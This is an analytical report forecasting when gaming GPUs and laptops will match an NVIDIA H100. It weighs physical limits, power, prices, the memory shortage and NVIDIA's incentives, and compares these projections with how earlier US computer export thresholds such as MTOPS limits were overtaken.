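Epoch AI fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that two variables, transistor size and the number of cores, explained almost all of the progress. It then projected both trends forward until each reached a limit, and repeated this 1,000 times with different limits. The limit on transistor size was mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometers, and never below 0.7. The limit on the number of cores was set by the smallest number of transistors that can make a useful core. In the median projection, transistors stopped shrinking in 2030 and core counts stopped growing in about 2033.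 Across the projections, progress stopped between 2027 and 2035, at a speed of 100 to 1,000 TFLOP/s in general-purpose 32-bit arithmetic.

Chips released since then allow a first check. On recent NVIDIA graphics chips, general-purpose speed is a quarter of FP16 Tensor Core speed with 16-bit accumulation, so the missing figures can easily be calculated from this ratio.

| GPU | On sale | General-purpose 32-bit, TFLOP/s |
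|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 35.6 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 82.6 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 104.8 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 2025 | 126 |

The RTX 5090 passed the bottom of Epoch AI's predicted range of performance ceilings two years before the earliest date on which Epoch AI expected progress to stop, so the low end of that range was too low. From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090, speed doubled every 2.8 years, close to the 2.69 years that Epoch AI had found for top GPUs before 2022. A more optimistic projection by Intel, which Epoch AI cites, had chips reaching 1,000 TFLOP/s, 9.5 times the speed of the RTX 5090, around 2030.

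The model assumes that transistors will keep shrinking as steadily as they did in the previous 15 years, which already looks doubtful for gaming cards. NVIDIA used the same manufacturing process for the RTX 5090 as for the RTX 4090, even though TSMC had a denser one in production by 2024, so physical limits did not force the choice. The number of transistors per core has not fallen either. The lowest figure among machine-learning GPUs in Epoch AI's data was about 2.4 million, while the RTX 4090 has about 4.7 million per active core. Tensor Cores, which the model ignores, account for part of the difference.

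That omission matters here because the H100 does only 67 TFLOP/s in general-purpose arithmetic, below the whole predicted range, and reaches 989 TFLOP/s by using Tensor Cores. NVIDIA built it with 2022 technology, so physical limits cannot prevent a desktop card from matching it, though they can keep such a card expensive, hot and large.

If gaming cards keep their present ratio of Tensor Core speed to general-purpose speed, they will need a general-purpose speed of about 247 TFLOP/s to match the H100. That is within the predicted range, and most of the projected dates for gaming cards fall before the median date for transistors to stop shrinking.

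A limit on transistor improvement would affect laptops more. The largest GPUs can improve on the RTX 5090 by a factor of at most 9.5. If laptop chips can improve by the same factor as those GPUs, the best gaming laptop, which needs a factor of 4.3 to 5.5, will match the H100 only if the ceiling is in the upper part of the estimated range. An ordinary laptop needs a factor of 49, which better transistors alone could not provide. It would also need much larger matrix units, as in RTX Spark, or something else the model leaves out, such as circuits stacked in three dimensions. The date of around 2040 for ordinary laptops therefore depends on design changes that nobody has yet made in cheap machines.

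Chip size is also limited, because the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon exposes at most 858 square millimeters at a time. The RTX 5090's chip covers 750 square millimeters, so its successor's chip can be only 14% larger unless NVIDIA joins several chips together.

### Power

Gaming cards have become faster largely by drawing more power. From the RTX 2080 Ti to the RTX 5090, TPP rose by a factor of 3.7 and the power limit by a factor of 2.2, from 260 to 575 watts. TPP per watt rose by a factor of only 1.7 in more than six years. Measured in doublings, about three fifths of the TPP gain came from the increase in power.

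Graphics cards cannot keep gaining speed by drawing more power for long. At the RTX 5090's efficiency, a card matching the H100 would draw about 1,360 watts. An ordinary North American outlet supplies around 1,600, leaving about 240 for the rest of the computer. The machine would heat a room like an electric space heater. European outlets can deliver about twice as much power, but manufacturers want to sell the same card everywhere. The hardware site TechSpot also measured the RTX 5090 drawing 590 watts, close to its power connector's 600-watt rating.

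If NVIDIA kept its flagships at 575 watts, the date would depend on efficiency alone:

| Efficiency trend | Doubling time, years | Date for gaming cards at 575 watts |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in general | 2.7 | June 2028 |
| Machine-learning GPUs | 3.0 | October 2028 |
| GeForce flagships since the RTX 2080 Ti | 8.6 | Late 2035 |

The last date is probably far too late, because NVIDIA has been running its gaming chips fast instead of efficiently. The 300-watt version of the RTX PRO 6000 uses the same chip as the RTX 5090 and has a slightly higher rated TPP at about half the power, although it may not hold its rated clock speed under a heavy load. A larger chip at a lower clock speed could be much more efficient without a new manufacturing process. It would also cost more to make, so meeting a power limit tends to raise the price.

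### Price

TechSpot compared ten generations of NVIDIA flagships. The GTX 285 of the late 2000s cost $360, or $558 in today's money, and was about 60% faster in games than its predecessor. The RTX 5090 costs $1,999 and is about 30% faster than the RTX 4090. Flagship performance has still grown at a decent rate because buyers have so far accepted the higher prices.

At around $500, progress has slowed much more. In TechSpot's tests, gaming performance at that price rose by 140% between 2010 and 2015 and by even more in the next five years, but by only 50% from the RTX 3070 of 2020 to the RTX 5070 of 2025. TPP rose by almost the same percentage between those two cards, from about 1,300 to 1,976.

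A gain of 50% in five years means a doubling time of 8.5 years. At that rate, the typical gaming PC, starting from an RTX 3060, would match the H100 around 2063 instead of between 2036 and 2041. A single five-year period is weak evidence for such a long projection, but slow progress in mid-range cards could delay the typical PC by decades while hardly affecting the date for the best card.

TechSpot blames manufacturing costs. It estimates that a wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips, cost about $18,000 on TSMC's 4-nanometer process in 2022 and costs about $29,000 on its 2-nanometer process in 2026. A wafer holds roughly 70 chips as large as the RTX 5090's. If half of them work, the newer process adds about $310 per usable chip.

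NVIDIA keeps about 75% of its revenue as gross profit. To preserve that margin, it would have to raise the price of a $2,000 card by four times the extra cost, or more than $1,200. Wafer prices therefore make it likely that the first gaming card to match the H100 will cost well over $2,000, though they do not by themselves rule out a large chip on a new process.

### The memory shortage

Every graphics card needs memory chips, and AI data centers are buying them in enormous quantities. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that NVIDIA alone had committed to buy $160 billion of memory (*Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*). Memory makers have shifted production toward AI customers, which leaves less for other buyers.

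Gaming cards with more memory were the first to be delayed. NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super series was expected to use 3 GB chips in place of 2 GB ones. In July, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 SUPER GPUs Have Reportedly Arrived At AIBs* (Khan, 2026) reported that the cards were ready but on hold, and that a 3 GB chip cost $60 to $70. *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* (Morales, 2026) put that at two to three times the price of a 2 GB chip, so each gigabyte cost up to twice as much. According to leaks collected in Tech Times' *RTX 50 Super Reportedly Slipping to 2027* (2026), the 18 GB and 24 GB models faced the longest delays.

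At those prices, an 80 GB gaming card would need 27 memory chips costing $1,600 to $1,900 in total, nearly the launch price of an RTX 5090. The projections of an 80 GB gaming card in 2029 or 2030 don't assume memory costs anywhere near this high, so they look too early unless prices fall.

The shortage has also reduced the supply of cards already on sale. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay*, a Chinese distribution forum reported in November that NVIDIA's partners would get 20% to 30% fewer gaming GPUs from November through January, after a reported cut of 15% to 20% at the start of the year. The forum post covers only China, and NVIDIA has not confirmed it. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%*, found an American listing for an RTX 5090 at more than $6,200. At that price, which comes from a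 single listing and may not reflect the wider market, the 38 cards needed to pass the 16-H100 line would cost about $236,000 instead of $76,000.

Sales figures are less clear. Shipments of desktop graphics cards reached a four-year high of 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026. Lilly (2026), in *Desktop GPU Shipments Surge To 4-Year High*, attributed this to buyers rushing to beat price rises. Shipments fell by 9.9% to 11.2 million the next quarter, according to Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*. Some of that drop must reflect the end of the rush. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* put the decline from a year earlier at 6.6%. But Peddie also forecasts that shipments will shrink by 9.1% a year to 2028, and in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (2026) links pressure on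 the gaming market to AI's demand for memory. Lower sales would slow the spread of fast cards but would not change the performance of the best one.

In October, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* relayed a leaked notice that NVIDIA would reserve the RTX 5090's chip for professional and data-center products. The top gaming card would be a 24 GB version of the RTX 5080. Two leakers with a track record in this market backed the claim, but it remains unverified. If the new version is as fast as the existing RTX 5080, it has a TPP of about 3,600, or 0.23 of an H100, and passing the line would take 71 of them. The fastest gaming card in production would then be slower than the fastest in 2022.

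The shortage and the competition for wafers affect the crossing date mainly through the next generation of gaming cards. On NVIDIA's usual two-year schedule, the next flagship would have appeared in early 2027. TechPowerUp cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that mass production of the Rubin gaming cards had been due by the end of 2027 and may now slip further. These constraints have therefore probably delayed the next flagship by at least a year, and they may push back each later generation as well.

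### NVIDIA's reasons to hold gaming cards back

NVIDIA's professional card uses the same chip as the RTX 5090 but costs about four times as much. This price gap gives NVIDIA the incentive IAPS described to keep gaming cards less useful for AI. Besides the technical limits on gaming cards, IAPS points to a software license that forbids using them in data centers.

Governments could strengthen the incentive. IAPS recommended that chip makers design consumer GPUs that are more clearly distinct from data-center ones, and that US officials refuse export exceptions for consumer GPUs well suited to large AI workloads.

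NVIDIA's business has also shifted toward data centers. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, NVIDIA earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue from them. Blackwood (2026) calculates in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that this is about 93%, with roughly $8.2 billion left for everything else. That remainder includes gaming. Andreadis (2026) noted in *NVIDIA's Q2 2027 financial report doesn't mention GeForce RTX or Gaming* that the August report gave no gaming figure.

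secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, shows that NVIDIA's revenue outside data centers grew 42% in a year. Data-center revenue rose 110%, so the share from everything else fell from about 10% to 7%. NVIDIA has no reason to abandon gamers, but when wafers and memory are scarce, it earns more by using them in data-center products. The same TechPowerUp report gives waits of 26 to 40 weeks for new B300 orders and cites industry sources who expect wafers freed by the gaming cuts to go to data-center chips.

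IAPS thought the incentive might reverse if consumer GPUs became the only AI hardware that American companies could sell in China. That is now nearly the case. NVIDIA's forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from data-center computing in China, according to secwatch.observer. Yet NVIDIA has reportedly cut gaming supply to China instead of raising it, probably because customers elsewhere will buy every data-center chip it can make. If so, the reversal would also require a slump in that demand.

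NVIDIA has been limiting its gaming cards to protect its data-center business since at least 2018. Dates projected from the GeForce record since then already reflect those limits, so keeping them would add no further delay. A change of policy could bring the dates forward abruptly. If NVIDIA doubled the work that GeForce Tensor Cores do per clock cycle, gaming cards could match the H100 one generation earlier than the average growth rate in that record implies.

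### Demand for local AI and competition

People who run AI agents all day pay a cloud company for every token. IDC argues that these charges will become unsustainable for many tasks, and that running simple jobs on hardware the buyer already owns is one of the few ways to keep agent use growing. NVIDIA and Microsoft designed RTX Spark computers around this idea. Their software lets a company's administrators decide what an agent may access and have sensitive requests sent to a model on the machine.

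According to IDC, the main obstacle to local AI is that the best models are available only through the cloud. In June 2026, none of their developers sold a subscription that split the work between a data center and the customer's own GPU. Until one does, local AI depends on open models, which IDC expects to keep trailing the best ones.

Even strong demand would raise TPP less than memory capacity and bandwidth, which manufacturers would improve first because they matter most to a single user waiting for an answer. But agents read long documents, and processing a long prompt takes a lot of arithmetic. A manufacturer can make much faster chips once it decides that AI speed sells computers. Apple's new matrix units, for example, raised the measured speed of its best laptop chip 4.4 times in one generation. A second step like that is less likely, but it would let a unified-memory laptop match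 the H100 several years sooner.

Competition could force such decisions. RTX Spark makes NVIDIA a fourth serious supplier of Windows PC chips, alongside Intel, AMD and Qualcomm. The pressure is weaker in graphics cards. AMD gained market share in the third quarter, but its best card would have to be five times as fast to match an H100. Tech Times reported that AMD's next generation of gaming cards had slipped to 2027, and TechPowerUp has since reported a rumor of 2028. Del Sozzo and colleagues found AMD and Intel closing the gap with NVIDIA in data-center GPUs, so AMD could probably build a much faster gaming card if it expected enough buyers.

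Chinese manufacturers are a less certain factor. IAPS thought Chinese-made AI chips would likely perform about as well as high-end consumer GPUs. A card that fast would not match an H100, but it could lower prices. Chinese memory makers may have an effect sooner, since TechSpot expects their competition to help lower memory prices.

### Two chips in one card

Joining two chips in one package allows a GPU to be larger than a single chip can be. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that NVIDIA did this with its Blackwell data-center GPUs, after its largest chips had neared the maximum size that the printing equipment allows. Smaller chips also waste less silicon, because a defect spoils less of it. NVIDIA had put two GPUs on one board before, but the link between them was slow. The current link is fast enough for the pair to work as one GPU. Apple already sells a consumer desktop built this way,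 the Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra.

A graphics card with two chips of the kind used in the 300-watt RTX PRO 6000 would have a combined TPP of 14,044, or 0.89 of an H100's, at about 600 watts. A further gain of 13% would match the H100, so NVIDIA could probably reach that performance in its next flagship without waiting for better transistors. But each of these chips sells for over $8,000 in a professional card, and NVIDIA cannot make enough of them. A two-chip GeForce therefore seems unlikely before the shortage ends.

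### Secondhand H100s

A private buyer can also get an H100's performance by buying a used H100, which cloud companies may sell as they install newer chips. The PCIe version is easier to use at home, but the buyer has to add the cooling that a server would normally provide.

For most buyers, the alternative to a used H100 is a gaming card. Matching the TPP of one PCIe H100 takes 1.8 RTX 5090s, which cost $3,600 at the launch price and about $11,200 at the $6,200 per card in Faisal's listing. For a used H100 to be cheaper than that, its price would have to fall by between two thirds and nine tenths from the $34,000 that Epoch AI gives for 2022. Many buyers would pay somewhat more for the H100's 80 GB of faster memory.

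Scarcity makes a quick fall less likely, because a company that has to wait half a year or more for a B300 has good reason to keep its H100s running. Electricity costs do not force companies to retire the H100 either, since the B300 does only about 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt. But the next generation is already arriving, and Shilov (2026) reports a record first quarter of sales for it in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

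A slump in AI spending would flood the market with used H100s, make memory cheap again, and leave NVIDIA with spare wafers for gaming GPUs. TechSpot considers such a slump a matter of time and expects NVIDIA to return to gaming when it comes, though it concedes that this may be wishful thinking about memory prices. NVIDIA is betting heavily against a slump, having raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter.

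### How far each force moves the dates

Unless the table names another device, the shifts below are relative to April 2029, the projected date for gaming cards based on their record since the RTX 2080 Ti. The shifts overlap, so they should not be added together. For example, a two-chip card and larger Tensor Cores are alternative ways to skip the same generation.

| Force | Shift | Basis |
|---|---|---|
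| Physical limits, gaming cards | 0 to 1 year later | Judgment |
| Physical limits, ordinary laptops | No match without major design changes | Calculated from Epoch AI's ceiling |
| Power held at 575 watts | About 1 year later, at most 6.5 | Judgment; the maximum is calculated |
| Stalled mid-range progress, typical gaming PC | 22 to 27 years later than 2036 to 2041 | Calculated from one five-year period |
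| Shortage of memory and wafers | 1 to 2 years later | Judgment, from reported launch delays |
| Continued limits on gaming cards | None, since the record includes them | Judgment |
| Larger Tensor Cores or a two-chip card | About 2 years earlier | Judgment, one generation saved |
| Local AI and competition, gaming cards | 0 to 1 year earlier | Judgment |
| Local AI and competition, unified-memory machines | 1 to 3 years earlier than their middle-rate dates | Judgment |
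| Secondhand H100s | None for new cards, but private buyers can own an H100 sooner | By definition |

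## How earlier performance thresholds were overtaken

For decades, the US government has restricted exports of computers whose speed, as calculated from their design, exceeds a set limit. Ordinary hardware has caught up with these limits several times. Forecasts of when this would happen exist for some of the limits, so the projected dates can be compared with what happened.

### The export limits of the 1990s

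In the 1990s the Commerce Department rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, the score gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers. Export limits varied by destination, and the most disputed ones applied to "Tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

In 1992, any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export license, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. From 1996 the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 rose as follows:

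| Date of change | License limit, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a doubling about every 1.3 years. Officials based each of the later limits on a short-term forecast. They chose 12,300 because they expected an eight-processor Intel server to reach 12,251 in mid-2000, and 28,000 because they expected one to reach 26,000 in early 2001. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which set the 28,000 limit, gives continuing technological advances as the reason.

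GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the audit agency of Congress, describes how the White House justified raising the limits. The White House had concluded that computers at every level had significant military uses, but that machines below the new limits were too common to control.

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described fixed supercomputer limits as obsolete and favored indexing them. MIRI's 16-H100 threshold would be hard to index because raising it would allow faster secret training.

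### The 1995 forecast

The 1996 limits drew on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. It tried to identify the most powerful computers that governments could no longer track. A computer is hard to track if it is small, cheap in its basic version, easy to upgrade, and sold in large numbers through independent dealers. The study assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after launch, once a secondhand market had developed.

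On this basis, they put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and forecast that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. These figures were for servers and workstations with many processors, not home computers. The 16,000 figure was more speculative than the 7,500 figure, which required little guesswork because machines that would be two years old in 1997 were already coming onto the market.

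Whether the forecast came true depends on which machines one counts. In the 1999 report, GAO lists an eight-processor Intel server at 8,983 MTOPS and says such servers first appeared that summer, so mainstream Intel servers passed 7,500 MTOPS about two years later than forecast. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that officials expected a four-processor server with about 24,000 MTOPS in the fall of 2000. If it arrived on time, such servers passed 16,000 MTOPS up to a year late.

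Clusters of ordinary computers passed 16,000 MTOPS on time, and by May 1999 clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues had deliberately not based their figures on clusters, because slow links between the machines made clusters unsuitable for many problems.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the study for offering no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. The study's criteria were also too vague for anyone to say when its forecast came true. For example, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

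In 1998 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration announced that a 1995 study's predictions had "proved correct". It cited the prediction that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997, but the study had called twice that level uncontrollable in 1995. A follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), found hardware controls still viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

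### The Power Mac G4

Apple launched the Power Mac G4 desktop computer in August 1999. Steve Jobs said at the launch that the US government classified it as a supercomputer and that Apple could not export it, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”*. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* describes a Pentagon ban on sales in 50 countries.

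GAO lists the 400 MHz G4 chip at 2,469 MTOPS, above a separate limit of 2,000 for Tier 3 countries. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above that limit to a Tier 3 country, and several departments then had ten days to object. If none did, a civilian buyer could receive the computer without a license, but a military buyer needed one. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan didn't need a license, and exports were prohibited only to a few countries, such as Iran and Iraq.

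In July 1999, before the G4 went on sale, the White House announced that the 2,000 limit would rise to 6,500. TechJunkie also cites this announcement against Apple's version. The higher limit took effect early in 2000, so the 400 MHz model needed the extra paperwork for about five months.

The 2,000 MTOPS limit had lasted three years and eight months before mass-market desktops passed it. AMD's 700 MHz Athlon, a chip for ordinary PCs, also exceeded it in 1999, with 2,130 MTOPS. Officials at what is now the Bureau of Industry and Security had predicted this accurately, saying in a statement that they expected companies to sell single chips above the limit by late 1999 or early 2000. But they were looking only a short time ahead and knew the manufacturers' plans.

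Even manufacturers' plans for about a year ahead can be wrong. The estimates that GAO collected from manufacturers in October 1999 included a 750 MHz G4 by July 2000, but Apple's fastest desktop that summer still ran at 500 MHz, so the estimate was 50% too high. They also included a speed of 1,000 MHz for Intel's next chip, due in the second half of 2000. Intel launched it that November at up to 1,500 MHz, so that estimate was a third too low.

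### Why the government replaced MTOPS

By 2000 the measure itself was no longer reliable. GAO called MTOPS outdated and invalid because it depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and ignored memory and the links between processors. The limit also applied only to single machines, so a country that could not buy one computer above 28,000 MTOPS could link smaller ones into a cluster two and a half times as fast.

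In 2001, two more expert reviews recommended dropping MTOPS. But Congress had written the measure into a 1997 law, and the government kept using it until 2006.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS overstated the scientific performance of cheap processors by up to a factor of two, because it counted their new multimedia instructions, which did many operations on short numbers at once. MTOPS gave a 32-bit operation two thirds of the weight of a 64-bit one, so a chip that could do twice as many 32-bit operations as 64-bit ones scored a third higher on the 32-bit operations. TPP avoids this flaw by making the weight proportional to the bit length.

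The replacement counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and by 0.3 for other machines. This suited weapons simulations but would be useless for AI, which relies on the operations on shorter numbers that the bureau stopped counting. A measure can therefore go out of date when people start using computers differently, as could happen to TPP if 4-bit training became standard.

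The bureau also relied on a forecast for its lower limit, which covered computer technology and software. It based that limit on chips that manufacturers expected to have in production by the end of 2007, such as a 4 GHz dual-core version of Intel's Itanium, but Intel's dual-core Itaniums of 2007 ran at less than 1.7 GHz. Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* records a further increase in the limit for complete computers in 2016.

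### The RTX 4090 and the 4,800 limit

The first US export rule for AI chips, issued in October 2022, covered chips that had very fast links to other chips and a TPP of at least 4,800, just below the 4,992 of NVIDIA's A100. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, went on sale the same month with a TPP of 5,285, but the rule did not cover it because it lacked such links. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links, and the RTX 4090 then needed authorization for export to China.

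According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, the 2023 rule judges chips by TPP, performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area) and whether the manufacturer designed or marketed them for data centers. A data-center chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can need a license if its performance density is high enough. Other chips are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, whatever their density. Above that, exporters can use a faster procedure based on notifying the government, and the RTX 4090 qualified for it.

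NVIDIA instead made slower cards for China:

| Card | Advertised AI TOPS | TPP | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 1,321 | 5,285 | 0.33 |
| RTX 4090 D (China) | 1,177 | 4,708 | 0.30 |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 6,704 | 0.42 |
| RTX 5090 D (China) | 2,375 | 4,750 | 0.30 |

NVIDIA disabled about a ninth of the cores in the RTX 4090 D. The RTX 5090 D has as many active cores as the ordinary RTX 5090, and NVIDIA cut only its AI speed, so it loses little in games. A later version has 24 GB of memory instead of 32.

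Both Chinese cards stay within 2% of the limit. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the limit, so a gaming card that NVIDIA keeps below 4,800 TPP cannot match an H100. A per-device limit can therefore delay the crossing date indefinitely in one country, although 54 of these cards would exceed the 16-H100 line.

Apparently no one published a forecast of when a gaming card would reach a TPP of 4,800. But one can test the crossing-date formula by applying it as of September 2020, when the RTX 3090 had just come out with a TPP of 2,277, which is 1.08 doublings short of 4,800.

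| Rate | Doubling time, years | Calculated date | Compared with October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.43 | April 2022 | 6 months too early |
| Middle | 2.3 | March 2023 | 5 months too late |
| GeForce record at the time (one generation) | 6.2 | Mid-2027 | More than 4 years too late |

The middle rate gave a good forecast here, although it has overestimated how quickly gaming cards would match the H100. The forecast from the GeForce record was poor because that record covered only one weak generation, and the RTX 4090 then made the largest jump in the series. The May 2033 date for gaming cards to match the H100 is also based on a single weak generation, so it deserves little weight.

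### Ordinary server processors

The 2023 rule also covered chips that regulators probably had not meant to control. CSET checked more than 900 AI chip products and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon processors, which are ordinary server CPUs, appeared to need an expedited license for China. Three processors from the startup Tachyum and one from Tesla might need a full license.

CSET notes that the Commerce Department left CPUs off the list of chip types for these controls but named them in a separate control that it updated at the same time. The department either did not intend to cover CPUs or expected them to stay below the limits for years. If it expected the latter, it was wrong almost immediately, because most of the processors CSET identified reached volume production in 2024.

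They passed the limits because designers had added matrix units for AI. Moving data between a CPU and a separate AI chip causes delays, and it takes more complicated software. A 64-core Xeon from late 2023 can do 2,048 operations per core on 8-bit integers in each tick of the clock, compared with 256 using Intel's older instructions. At 2.9 GHz:

64 cores × 2,048 operations × 2.9 billion ticks = 380 trillion operations per second

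Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 3,041, or 0.19 of an H100's. With the older instructions, the TPP would be 380. The rule starts at 2,400 for data-center chips of moderate density, so one design change took the processor from far below that threshold to above it.

The score also depends on the clock speed. At its guaranteed base speed of 1.9 GHz, the same processor has a TPP of 1,992, which is below the limit. CSET used the highest speed that all cores can sustain together, but noted that the government had not said which speed to use.

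MIRI's draft agreement could have the same problem, because it covers hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. It takes 84 of these Xeons, or 42 ordinary two-processor servers, to exceed the 16-H100 threshold. Many companies that have never trained a large AI model own that many servers.

### Which way the forecasts erred

| Level | Forecast | When ordinary hardware passed it | Error |
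|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 MTOPS | Late 1999 or early 2000 | Autumn 1999 (desktops) | A few months too late at most |
| 7,500 MTOPS | Late 1996 or 1997 | Summer 1999 (eight-processor servers) | About 2 years too early |
| 16,000 MTOPS | Before 2000 | By May 1999 (clusters), around fall 2000 (servers) | None for clusters, up to 1 year too early for servers |
| 4,800 TPP, gaming cards | None found | October 2022 | |
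| AI chip limits, server processors | Possibly "not for years" | By 2024 | Years too late, if officials expected this |

Desktops reached the thresholds much later than servers. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so a typical desktop reached 7,500 around then, seven years after the 1995 study expected the hardest-to-control machines to reach it. The date depended far more on the class of machine than on the growth rate, as it does for gaming cards and laptops today.

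Most explicit forecasts made several years ahead predicted dates that were too early, while other products tended to reach the rules' limits sooner than the people who wrote the rules expected. These few cases are weak evidence of a general bias, but they suggest that a two-year error is normal for this kind of projection, even when the forecasters know the industry well.

Ordinary computers also improved faster in the 1990s than gaming cards do now. The Bureau of Industry and Security puts Intel's 386, a PC processor from 1985, at about 6 MTOPS. The fastest Pentium III of October 1999 reached 1,710 MTOPS, which implies a doubling every 1.7 years. The TPP of GeForce flagships has doubled about every 3.1 years since 2018. At the older pace, gaming cards would match the H100 2.1 years after the RTX 5090's launch, instead of 3.8.

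The other difference is that supercomputers and desktops then shared their technology. Goodman and colleagues explain that a new processor cost billions of dollars to develop, and that only the markets for personal computers and workstations were large enough to earn this back. Supercomputer makers therefore used the same chips, which narrowed the gap between the two kinds of machine. Today data centers bring in over 90% of NVIDIA's revenue, and NVIDIA puts much larger Tensor Cores in its data-center chips than in its gaming cards.

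The effect shows in how long each data-center chip has stayed ahead of GeForce flagships on TPP:

| Data-center chip | First flagship to match it | Wait, years |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (June 2017) | RTX 3090 (September 2020) | 3.3 |
| A100 (May 2020) | RTX 4090 (October 2022) | 2.4 |
| H100 (March 2022) | None by December 2026 | More than 4.7 |

Judging by the first two waits, a gaming card would have matched the H100 by mid-2025. The longer GeForce records suggest a match between July 2028 and April 2029, which would make the wait six to seven years.
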